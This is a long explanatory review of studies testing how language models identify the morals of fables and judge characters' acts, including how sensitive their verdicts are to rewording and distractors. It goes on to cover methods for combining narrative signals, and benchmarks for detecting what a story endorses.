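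The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Guessing would give 20%.

| Model | Accuracy with no example | Accuracy with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.1% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4% | 73.6% |
| o3-mini | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.4% | 70.6% |

DeepSeek V3 did badly without an example, mainly because it often answered in the wrong format. Much smaller models did far worse even with an example. Mistral 7B, for instance, got 28.4% right.

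Nearly every model's most common mistake was to choose the moral based on the story's opening. This is worrying for anyone studying endorsement, because stories often reverse the first impression they give of a character.

The scores probably overstate how well the models infer morals from stories, since most of the fables and their morals are likely to be in the training data. Many morals are also conventional wisdom, which a model can recognize without the story. Marcuzzo and colleagues showed this by asking models to choose between each moral and its opposite, such as "Appearances are deceptive" and "Appearances are truthful". GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time with the fable and 89.8% without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 94.2% without it.

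A model that assumes every story endorses common values would do well on most fables. It would fail on stories with unusual values, where we most need to know what the story endorses. A better test would include many such stories, preferably new ones.

Small changes to the text also caused errors. The researchers inserted empty statements such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning and end of each fable, swapped characters for similar ones and added misleading adjectives. With all these changes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 71.7%, and Llama 3.3's fell by 10.5 points. Swapping the characters alone lowered each model's accuracy by less than two points.

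### Contradictory answers about the same moral

Marcuzzo and colleagues then reframed the task in two ways, first by asking about each moral separately as a true-or-false question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 82.2% accurate, but four out of five morals were wrong, so always answering "false" would score 80%. Claude accepted 92% of the right morals and about 20% of the wrong ones, the latter calculated from the published figures.

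In the other version, "None of the other options" replaced the right moral. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, chose that option 30.1% of the time. Claude chose it 17.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In 21% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly picked a moral, it had labeled that same moral false in the true-or-false version. The figure was 16% for Gemini and 38% for Claude.

The researchers say that the best models contradict themselves in roughly 20% of cases, but the percentages are shares of the models' errors. GPT-4o contradicts itself on about 15% of all the fables, Gemini on about 12% and Claude on about 31%.

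Some of the morals labeled wrong may be partly right, since a fable can support more than one lesson. The annotators' checks led the researchers to replace at least one option in 152 of the fables. But this ambiguity doesn't explain why a model would call a moral false and then choose it over "none". A prompt about endorsement should still offer "leave the matter open", but we can't assume a model will choose it when it should.

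The researchers also had three models write their own morals. The annotators rated GPT-4o's morals 3.83 out of 5 on average, slightly higher than Claude's and Llama's. But even a perfect moral would not show whether the story endorses some of the acts in it, such as the lion's jeer.

### Morals from readers in 14 countries

Readers can draw opposite lessons from the same plot. In Aesop's "The Ant and the Grasshopper", a hardworking ant refuses to share food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off and the ant's refusal is justified, while another may conclude that those who have plenty should share and the refusal is wrong.

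Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, tested whether models reproduce this variety. They chose one novel from each of 14 countries with different main languages and translated each novel's plot summary into all 14 languages. For each summary in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588 human morals. They told the models to answer as native speakers from the same countries.

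Programs scored how similar the morals were in meaning. GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) wrote morals that were closer to the ones individual people wrote than those were to one another. Readers in a separate survey also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

But the models' morals varied much less from one language to another. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's morals in 12 of the 14 languages. GPT-4o also sorted all the morals by the values they expressed. It found that 36% of the human morals expressed none of ten widely studied values, compared with 3% of the models'. Gemini found a smaller gap in the same direction. The models' morals emphasized popular values such as security and benevolence even more than people's did, and neglected less popular ones such as power and pleasure.

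Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural diversity, but culture made little difference to the human morals either. Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and the average was only about 0.01 higher for morals written in the same language. The human morals therefore varied mostly between individuals. The comparison is also between 14 answers by one model and answers by many people, and one person who wrote all 14 would probably repeat themselves too.

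The researchers also discarded about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-generated. This could have exaggerated the difference, but the results on similarity held when they put those morals back. So a model's answer about what a story endorses is probably close to the most common reading, but it is a poor guide to how many readers would disagree.

### Rewording a story without changing its events

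A model's verdict on an act should not depend on trivial details in the telling. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where users vote on whether the poster was at fault. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 11 new versions of each post:

- Three had surface edits, such as an added sentence about the weather.
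- Two had what the researchers call point-of-view changes. One retold the post in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed all references to the forum.
- Six added or changed a sentence to make the poster look better or worse, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

Four models from 2024 and 2025 then judged who was at fault. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which a model's verdict differed from its most common verdict in three attempts at the original post. The researchers also recorded how often those three verdicts differed.

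| Model | Attempts differed on the original | Flip rate, surface edits | Flip rate, point of view | Flip rate, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise because the 7.5% flip rate is within the 4% to 13% rate at which the models disagreed with themselves over three attempts. That comparison is a little generous, because three attempts have more chances to differ than a single new attempt has to depart from the usual verdict. A fair comparison would use a figure perhaps half as large. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict after surface edits nearly twice as often as its three attempts differed. Surface edits probably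 have a small effect, but the point-of-view changes clearly had a much larger one.

Most of the flips (58%) were serious, with the poster going from blamed to cleared or the reverse. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable.

Attempts to sway the verdict sometimes backfired. In one post, a man questioned whether his anxious girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models returned the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four gave a verdict against him. Across all the posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the poster by 1.9 percentage points. A novel's narrator who defends himself might also be judged more harshly, even if the novel endorses what he did.

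Repeating a question helps to identify fragile verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much a model's answers vary with *normalized entropy*:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here, p₁ to p₅ are the shares of answers giving each of the five possible verdicts. The entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are evenly divided among the five verdicts. Suppose we ask about the wolf 15 times, and the model blames him alone 12 times and both animals three times. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31. On the forum posts, the predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the original can therefore change its verdict when the wording changes.

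### Whether the point-of-view result is an error

Much of the 24.3% flip rate must come from something other than a change in point of view. The original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite doesn't change the point of view, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite.

A verdict may also change because the references to the forum were removed. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and used its labels, such as "You're the Asshole". If a model took this as a request to predict the forum's verdict, it would be right to apply the forum's standards, and equally right to apply more general ones once the references were gone. In that case, a change of verdict wasn't an error, because the model was answering two different questions.

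The judging prompt may also have affected the verdicts, because the researchers changed it along with the story. For the third-person versions, for example, the labels included "Main_At_Fault" and "Others_At_Fault". They also found that changing the prompt alone can flip a verdict.

A third-person retelling can also give readers good reason to change their minds. "My brother insulted me" is one person's account, which may leave something out, while "The brother insulted the main person" presents the insult as a fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites could subtly alter how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites of all kinds and agreed that every one kept the central conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in eight, and only one rewrite was flagged by both.

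To isolate the effect of point of view, researchers would need to change only who tells the story and keep the prompt, the labels and the references to the forum the same. They should also have people judge both versions. If people changed their verdicts as often as the models did, we could hardly call the models' changes errors.

The same reasoning applies to fiction. If the wolf narrated his own fable, a model could reasonably become less sure of the lion's guilt, because its only evidence would come from a thief. But it would be a mistake for the model to start accepting that the lamb rightfully belonged to the wolf.

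### Changing only the prompt

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text the same and changed how they asked about it. They used 1,200 original and rewritten posts. On the 100 originals, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of the models' verdicts. Moving the instructions to the *system prompt*, which developers use to give a model its general instructions, flipped 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was especially sensitive to this move and changed 39% of its verdicts.

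The reported overall agreement between the structured formats is 67.6%, with a kappa of 0.55. The averages for individual models are higher, from 71% to 78%, but changing the format still changes at least one verdict in five.

They conclude that the format matters more than the way the story is told. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the 1,200 texts to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Most verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, so fragile verdicts made up a much larger share of this sample.

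When the models were given the original posts with no instructions, the share of verdicts blaming only the poster fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. The overall flip rate of 55% for this format is less certain, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts and often disagreed with human annotators. Still, someone who pastes in a story and asks for "thoughts" will probably get a gentler judgment than someone who asks who was at fault.

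Having a model reason at length before answering hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2% of texts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so for 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### Unrelated text before the story

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated description before a moral question. The description could be positive, such as a pleasant picnic, neutral, such as getting ready for work, or negative, such as a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B.

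The most striking result is that, in scenarios with a clear right answer, negative descriptions lowered the small Llama model's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30% compared with no description. However, the model was choosing what to do, not judging someone else. Neutral descriptions also lowered the probability, so the unpleasantness itself accounted for only part of the drop.

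Judging other people's conduct is closer to judging characters. On 500 short descriptions of everyday acts, negative text raised Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20%. On 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, negative text raised the share of Gemma's verdicts that were "Everyone Sucks Here" by 7 percentage points. GPT-4.1's answers did not shift significantly in either test.

Shaw and colleagues tried two remedies on the task of choosing actions. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in some models. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen reasoned that a person who had just dealt with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood, and considered what such a person would likely do.

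Longer stories may influence later judgments too. According to *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), most models became less accurate in moral decisions after reading negative narratives, though a few, such as Nemotron-49B, were fairly stable. It is therefore safer to start a new conversation for each story, so that a murder in one doesn't affect the verdict on a white lie in the next.

Unpleasant surroundings can be relevant within a single story. If a novelist describes a foul smell just before a banker enters, the smell may be a hint about the banker. A model should use it as evidence of the novel's attitude toward him, but not to decide whether he committed fraud.

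### The right verdict for a different reason

A model can also reach the same verdict as people but give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), seven models judged 500 short moral questions, and three of five human annotators judged each question. The leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 (all from 2025), matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

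For three of the five types of question, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a list. One question was whether "No because I stole this car" is a good excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth. Everyone rejected it. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since drivers of stolen cars have to pay tolls too. All the models called it morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't explain why the excuse fails.

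When assessing excuses, human annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 38% of the time, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also mentioned broken promises much less than people did.

Where annotators could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge chooses harm and justice and the other chooses justice and respect, the overlap is 1/3. For the other reasons in the table, the figure is how often two judges chose the same one.

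| Reasons for | Two annotators | An annotator and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an everyday act wrong (principles) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Judging an excuse (principles) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Judging an excuse (main reason) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Judging what someone deserves | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The annotators didn't agree much about principles either, and the middle column includes four weaker models, so the low overlap is not strong evidence of a difference between people and machines. The systematic preference for "morally wrong" over "irrelevant" is better evidence. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so people from other backgrounds might give different reasons.

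A model could easily make the toll-booth mistake with "The Wolf and the Lion". If we ask what is wrong with the wolf's complaint, it might answer that stealing is wrong and miss the point of the fable, which is that the complaint is hollow because the wolf is a thief himself. Asking for a reason as well as a verdict makes such mistakes easier to find, although the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

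### Tests of newer models

The tests of morals, flip rates, distractors and reasons all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer of these errors. The closest test of 2026 models is *FocalLens* (2026), which measured how well GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified point of view and focalization in Charlotte Perkins Gilman's short story "The Yellow Wallpaper" and Jane Austen's novel *Persuasion*. The models were less accurate on *Persuasion*, perhaps because it is much longer. *FocalLens* did not test moral judgments, but a model that loses track of whose thoughts it is reading could mistake a character's opinion for the novel's.

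### Kinds of error and how to detect them

We can't detect most of these errors from a single answer, but a second question often reveals them. Error rates measured on older models may not apply to newer ones, but the checks should still work.

| Error | Symptom | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that the story has conventional values | The answer stays the same when we leave out the story | None |
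| Avoiding "none" or "left open" | The model chooses a moral that it calls false when asked about it alone | None |
| Judging by the opening | The verdict ignores how the story develops | One example in the prompt raised overall accuracy on fables by 3 to 6 points for most large models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Depending on the prompt's format | The verdict changes when the explanation comes first | Extended reasoning raised agreement by only 1 to 3 points in 2025 models |
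| Depending on how the story is told | The verdict changes after a retelling that should not affect it | None |
| Reacting to unrelated text | The verdict changes after an unpleasant description | Telling models to ignore it was unreliable; reasoning helped partly in small models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Giving the wrong reason for the right verdict | The explanation condemns a different act from the one in the question | None |
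| Giving only the most common reading | The moral is nearly the same whichever readers the prompt describes | Prompting in the readers' language increased variety for Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for GPT-4o |
| Treating quoted moral language as the text's own | The model blames a text for a claim that it repeats only to reject | Explaining the difference, with examples, removed most of GPT-4's mistakes in a 2024 test |

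## Combining the signals and testing the result

A narrator can be mistaken, a punishment can be undeserved, and reviewers can misread a book, so using several signals is safer than relying on one. To combine them into one label, we need to know how much weight to give each one.

### Turning signals into odds

The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the rate at which it appears with condemned acts divided by the rate at which it appears with approved ones. If narrators criticize 40% of the acts that stories condemn and 10% of the acts that stories approve of, criticism by the narrator has a ratio of 4. A signal with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way, and a signal with a ratio below 1 is evidence of approval.

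We start with the odds before we see any signals and multiply them by each ratio in turn. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| What we find | Ratio | Odds that the story condemns the act | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The narrator criticizes the act | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The sentiment toward the character is negative | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The character is punished | 2 | 24 to 1 | 96% |

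The result also depends on the starting odds. If stories of this kind approve of four acts for every one they condemn, the odds of condemnation start at 1 to 4, and the same three signals raise them to only 6 to 1, or 86%.

A missing signal also has a ratio. In the invented figures above, narrators don't criticize 60% of condemned acts and 90% of approved ones, so the ratio for an absence of criticism is 60/90, or about 0.67. That is only weak evidence of approval.

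### Signals that repeat each other

We can multiply the ratios only if each signal adds new information. Suppose the narrator calls an act "vile", and the sentiment program gives a negative score because it counts the word "vile". Multiplying both ratios would count the same word twice. Without the sentiment score, the odds are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, so the probability falls from 96% to 89%. The chance that we are wrong nearly triples, from 4% to 11%.

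The signals often depend on each other because most of them come from the same text. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) describes the same problem in systems that combine many rough labeling rules, where rules that use the same or similar input are often dependent. Even readers' reactions, which come from outside the text, can depend on the other signals, because readers have seen the same narrator's comments and the same ending.

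Two signals can also share an error. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, had the language model Gemma 4 31B rate the sentiment of 10,889 sentences from literary works. The model tended to rate sentences about violence, death or crime too negatively, even when the context was positive. If we used the same model to measure sentiment and to judge what a story endorses, it might count a rescuer's killing of a kidnapper against the rescuer both times.

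We can measure dependence with stories in which people have already labeled endorsement. Suppose we have 100 condemned acts and 100 approved ones (again, the numbers are invented):

| Signal | Condemned acts | Approved acts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator criticizes | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 4 |
| Negative sentiment, all acts | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 3 |
| Negative sentiment when the narrator criticizes | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
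| Negative sentiment when the narrator doesn't | 24 of 60 | 11 of 90 | 3.3 |

Negative sentiment adds nothing once we know that the narrator criticizes the act, but it is as useful as it first seemed when the narrator doesn't. We should therefore use a different ratio for sentiment in each case instead of ignoring it.

In practice we would need many more stories, since one of these figures depends on only ten acts. Each added signal also doubles the number of combinations, so six signals that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and most of those combinations will be rare. *Logistic regression*, a standard statistical method, avoids estimating each combination separately by fitting one weight per signal. It fits the weights together, so two overlapping signals are not both counted in full.

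Other methods estimate dependence without labeled examples. Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) introduced one in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*. On tasks such as classifying images, it scored up to 4.64 F1 points higher than methods that assume independence. However, *Dependency Structure Misspecification* found that results can depend heavily on which dependencies the user specifies, even if they all seem sensible, and recommends modeling only a few, if any. For endorsement, the obvious pair to model first is the narrator's comments and the sentiment score.

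### The fable, act by act

The table combines the signals for "The Wolf and the Lion". Its morals are the two candidates discussed earlier, and its sentiment column uses the score for "attack" in place of "steal" and "seize".

| Act | Narrator | Sentiment | Outcome | Morals | Label for the fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf steals the lamb | Condemns ("stolen") | Negative | Punished | Wrong | Condemned |
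| Lion takes the lamb | No comment | Negative | Rewarded | Wrong | Left open |
| Wolf accuses the lion and claims the lamb | No comment | Not scored | Mocked | Hollow, by one moral | Condemned |
| Lion jeers | Describes the tone only | Not scored | Neither | No verdict | Left open |

A language model's answer could fill another column, but it would be based on the same few sentences.

All the signals agree about the wolf's theft, though the first two depend on the narrator's choice of the word "stolen" and should count as one. There is less evidence about his complaint. The fable condemns his claim to the lamb, but his accusation that the lion robbed him could still be true.

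The signals conflict over the lion's robbery. The morals and the sentiment score count against him, while the outcome counts in his favor. The score and the outcome are both weak evidence here, because any use of force would get the same score and the plot only works if the lion succeeds.

To choose between three labels, we need to know how often each signal appears with each label. Here is a calculation for the robbery with invented rates, leaving out the sentiment score:

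| Signal | If condemned | If approved | If left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator doesn't comment | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Character is rewarded | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Readers' morals treat the act as wrong | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All three together | 8.4% | 3% | 14.4% |

If the three labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "left open" is 14.4 / (8.4 + 3 + 14.4), or 56%, compared with 33% for "condemned". The margin is narrow, and someone who used different rates could reasonably label the robbery "condemned". The label also applies only to the fable, not to the people who wrote the two morals, who consider the robbery wrong.

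"Left open" fits an act only when we have read the whole story and the signals that usually show whether the story endorses the act are missing or cancel out. If we have read only one chapter or can't tell whose words we are reading, the act needs a separate label, such as "can't tell".

Programs tend to score lower when this third answer is possible. Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested four language models on statements about two German short stories. When every statement was either true or false, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.84 to 1. On other statements, which could also be "not articulated" in the story, the best scores were 0.75 and 0.78. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since three answers leave more room for error than two.

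### Which signals to trust first

The value of a signal depends on the kind of story. In the invented figures for punishment given earlier, its ratio is 18 in a detective story (90% / 5%), 6 in a sitcom and only 1.5 in a tragedy. For the four kinds of story most discussed so far, a reasonable starting order is:

| Kind of story | Trust first | Why | Be careful with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables | What happens to the main wrongdoer, then the narrator's words | The outcome usually follows the act directly | Morals that a later editor added; the success of whoever punishes the wrongdoer |
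| Programs for young children | Rewards and punishments, then who is the hero | The makers want children to understand the lesson | The same cues in programs for teenagers |
| Adult novels | The narrator's judgments, once we have checked them against the rest of the book | Good characters suffer, and villains often succeed | Outcomes and overall scores for characters |
| Forum posts | Readers' votes for the community's view; the poster's own comments for the author's | The author is also the narrator, and readers state their verdicts | The poster's account of the other people involved |

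A program trained on one kind of story may also fail on another. Brei and colleagues trained BERT to spot verbal tics in excerpts from fiction. It scored 48 on other fiction but averaged only 18 when they included blog posts, forum posts and hotel reviews. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model trained on the same fiction, scored 50 on fiction and averaged 51 across the same mix.

### Training a classifier or prompting a model

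A program has to extract these signals from the text. We can train a *supervised classifier* on examples that people have labeled, or describe the task to a language model in a prompt. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, compared the two approaches on ten tasks, most of them literary. They gave the prompted models a description of each task and ten examples, while the classifiers learned from between about 200 and 4,200. These are six of the tasks:

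| Task | Most common answer | Best prompted model | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a folktale's type, out of 70 | 3.3% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Tell whether a machine is described as alive | 64.1% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Recognize stream of consciousness | 50.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Recognize sentences that introduce strange technology | 55.6% | 76.1% | 87.9% |
| Recognize haiku | 52.9% | 81.3% | 99.2% |
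| Tell recalled, retold and imagined stories apart | 40.5% | 41.2% | 68.2% |

The prompted models performed best only on the first two tasks, though they came close on several others. Bamman and colleagues conclude that prompting is competitive for established concepts, which probably appear in a model's training data, but does worse on concepts that researchers have newly defined. Haiku don't fit this explanation well, since they are an established concept.

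Those models are old, but newer results show a similar pattern. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) took 46 test sets from recent papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. Without any training examples, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46. But it did so on only four of the 38 test sets where the paper's method had been trained on the paper's own labels.

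Jev most often fell short because a label followed a convention that its name did not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, but Jev applied the label literally. Endorsement labels have similar conventions. Someone has to decide whether mockery counts as punishment, and a model can't infer that decision from the word "punished".

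Writing such rules into the question helped Jev, but only by 2.5 points on average. Labeled examples helped much more. Using 500 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan tried three ways to close the gap between Jev and the papers' methods:

| Method | Typical share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Train a small classifier, such as RoBERTa | 59% |
| Ask Jev several improved questions and combine the answers with logistic regression | 72% |
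| Train Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model | 97% |

The second method suits endorsement well. We could ask a separate question about each signal, such as whether the narrator criticizes the act, and use the regression to weight the answers. Anyone could then see which signals led to a label. If only accuracy matters, training a large open model is the better choice.

The advantage can also depend on the language. *LTG at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Rønningstad and Negi, 2025) assigned 22 roles, such as martyr and traitor, to people and organizations in news articles in five languages. Its trained classifier scored 47.8 overall and a prompted GPT-4o scored 41.8, but GPT-4o led in English, 37.0 to 31.3.

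Their classifier also needed the name of the person or organization it was classifying, and its score fell to 30.1 without it. It scored 39.0 when given as much of the article as would fit in its input, and did better with just the sentences around the name. Using only nearby sentences makes sense for roles in the news, but a program that looks for endorsement also needs the later passages that reveal the outcome.

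A program could label only the acts it is confident about and leave the rest to people. On three of six test sets where Jev was less accurate than the paper's method, it usually caught up when it answered only the questions it was confident about, which were 41% to 87% of the total. But we would have to check which acts the program skips, because they may be the ones we most want to know about.

### Editing one thing at a time

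A program can give the right label for a bad reason, for instance by calling every punished act condemned. To find out, we can change one detail of a story and see what happens to the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes *invariance tests*, in which the answer should stay the same, from *directional tests*, in which it should change in a particular way. We need both for endorsement. Here are some edits to the fable:

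| What we change | New version | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the names | The wolf and the lion get personal names | No label changes |
| Only the narrator's comment | The narrator adds that the lion had no more right to the lamb than the wolf | The lion's robbery changes from "left open" to "condemned" |
| Only the outcome | A shepherd catches the lion and takes back the lamb | "Condemned" becomes more likely for the robbery, and the label may change |

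The outcome should not always decide the label. If the wolf escaped with the lamb, the narrator would still say that the wolf had stolen it, so the theft should still be labeled "condemned", with a slightly lower probability. People should therefore read both versions and say which labels they expect before anyone runs the program.

These edits also reveal redundant signals. If we delete the narrator's criticism and the sentiment score changes as much as the narrator signal, the program has probably been counting the same words twice.

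Even edits to the names are worth testing. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that changing only gender and pronouns shifted the judgments of all six families of language models it tested. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) studies how models explain success and failure, using pairs that differ mainly in the outcome, such as a lawyer who wins a case before the Supreme Court and one who loses. The same kind of pair would work for testing endorsement.

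Feelings are harder to test. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding an emotion such as pride or fear to a situation reversed up to 20% of the models' verdicts. In a story, a thief's pride or remorse may be a clue to what the author thinks of the theft, so a label that changes with the emotion isn't necessarily wrong.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind. Experts made small edits to examples from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's time was enough to produce roughly 1,000 edited examples.

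They also recommend strict scoring, which gives credit for a story only if the model gets every version of it right. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of four versions and its errors are unrelated, it will get all four right for only 66% of stories. But even a perfect score can't prove that the model understands endorsement, because nobody can test every possible edit.

As in the earlier tests, it helps to run the original several times and use unfamiliar stories. If a model has memorized *Macbeth*, its answer may not change when a new ending lets Macbeth keep the crown.

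### Reporting hard cases separately

Ordinary cases can hide a program's failures on the acts that matter most. Suppose we test two programs on 1,000 acts, 100 of which involve a rewarded villain or a punished hero (the results are invented):

| | 900 ordinary acts | 100 hard acts | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, which mostly follows the outcome | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Program B | 90% | 70% | 88% |

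The totals are almost the same, but Program A would get Cordelia's honesty wrong, along with most acts like it. A report should therefore give separate results for rewarded villains, punished heroes, narrators whose values the work rejects, and acts that the story leaves open. Each group has to be large enough to measure, because with only 25 punished heroes, a score of 80% could easily be off by 16 points.

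Suslov and Hashimoto's results show that this can happen with real data. They used Gemma's ratings to train smaller models and tested them on 1,923 sentences from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, which two people had rated from 1 to 10. Most of the sentences were close to neutral. A program that always answered 5 was off by 0.60 points on average and beat every real model, including BERT-base, which was off by 0.73. On the 305 sentences that were clearly positive or negative, BERT-base was still off by 0.73, while the program that always answered 5 was off by 1.96.

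### What existing benchmarks cover

Anyone who builds such a system will also want to compare it with others on a shared test, or *benchmark*. In *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025), the researchers listed 50 tasks involved in understanding narratives and looked for benchmarks that test them. They found 78 possible benchmarks, only half of which had data that anyone could use, and estimated that these covered about 27% of the tasks. For the abilities that matter most here, they found the following:

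| Ability | Benchmarks found |
|---|---|
| Identifying who speaks | SODA-EVAL, CoSER |
| Identifying the point of view and focalization | None |
| Recognizing evaluative language | None |
| Identifying a character's role | Crab, Ditto |
| Working out what caused an event | None |
| Finding the moral | MoralBench, MORABLES |

The gaps include two of the most useful signals, the narrator's judgments and the link between an act and its outcome. Some of the datasets described earlier could help fill these gaps, but Hamilton and colleagues counted only datasets already packaged for testing language models. *FocalLens* has since tested focalization, but on only two works.

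Even the tasks with benchmarks are only partly covered. Hamilton and colleagues consider the moral of a story a matter of interpretation, with several possible answers, but both benchmarks accept only one. All but two of the benchmarks they examined have this problem. None of the 50 tasks involves judging whether a story approves of a particular act, so doing well on all of them would not show that a system can tell what a story endorses from what it only depicts.
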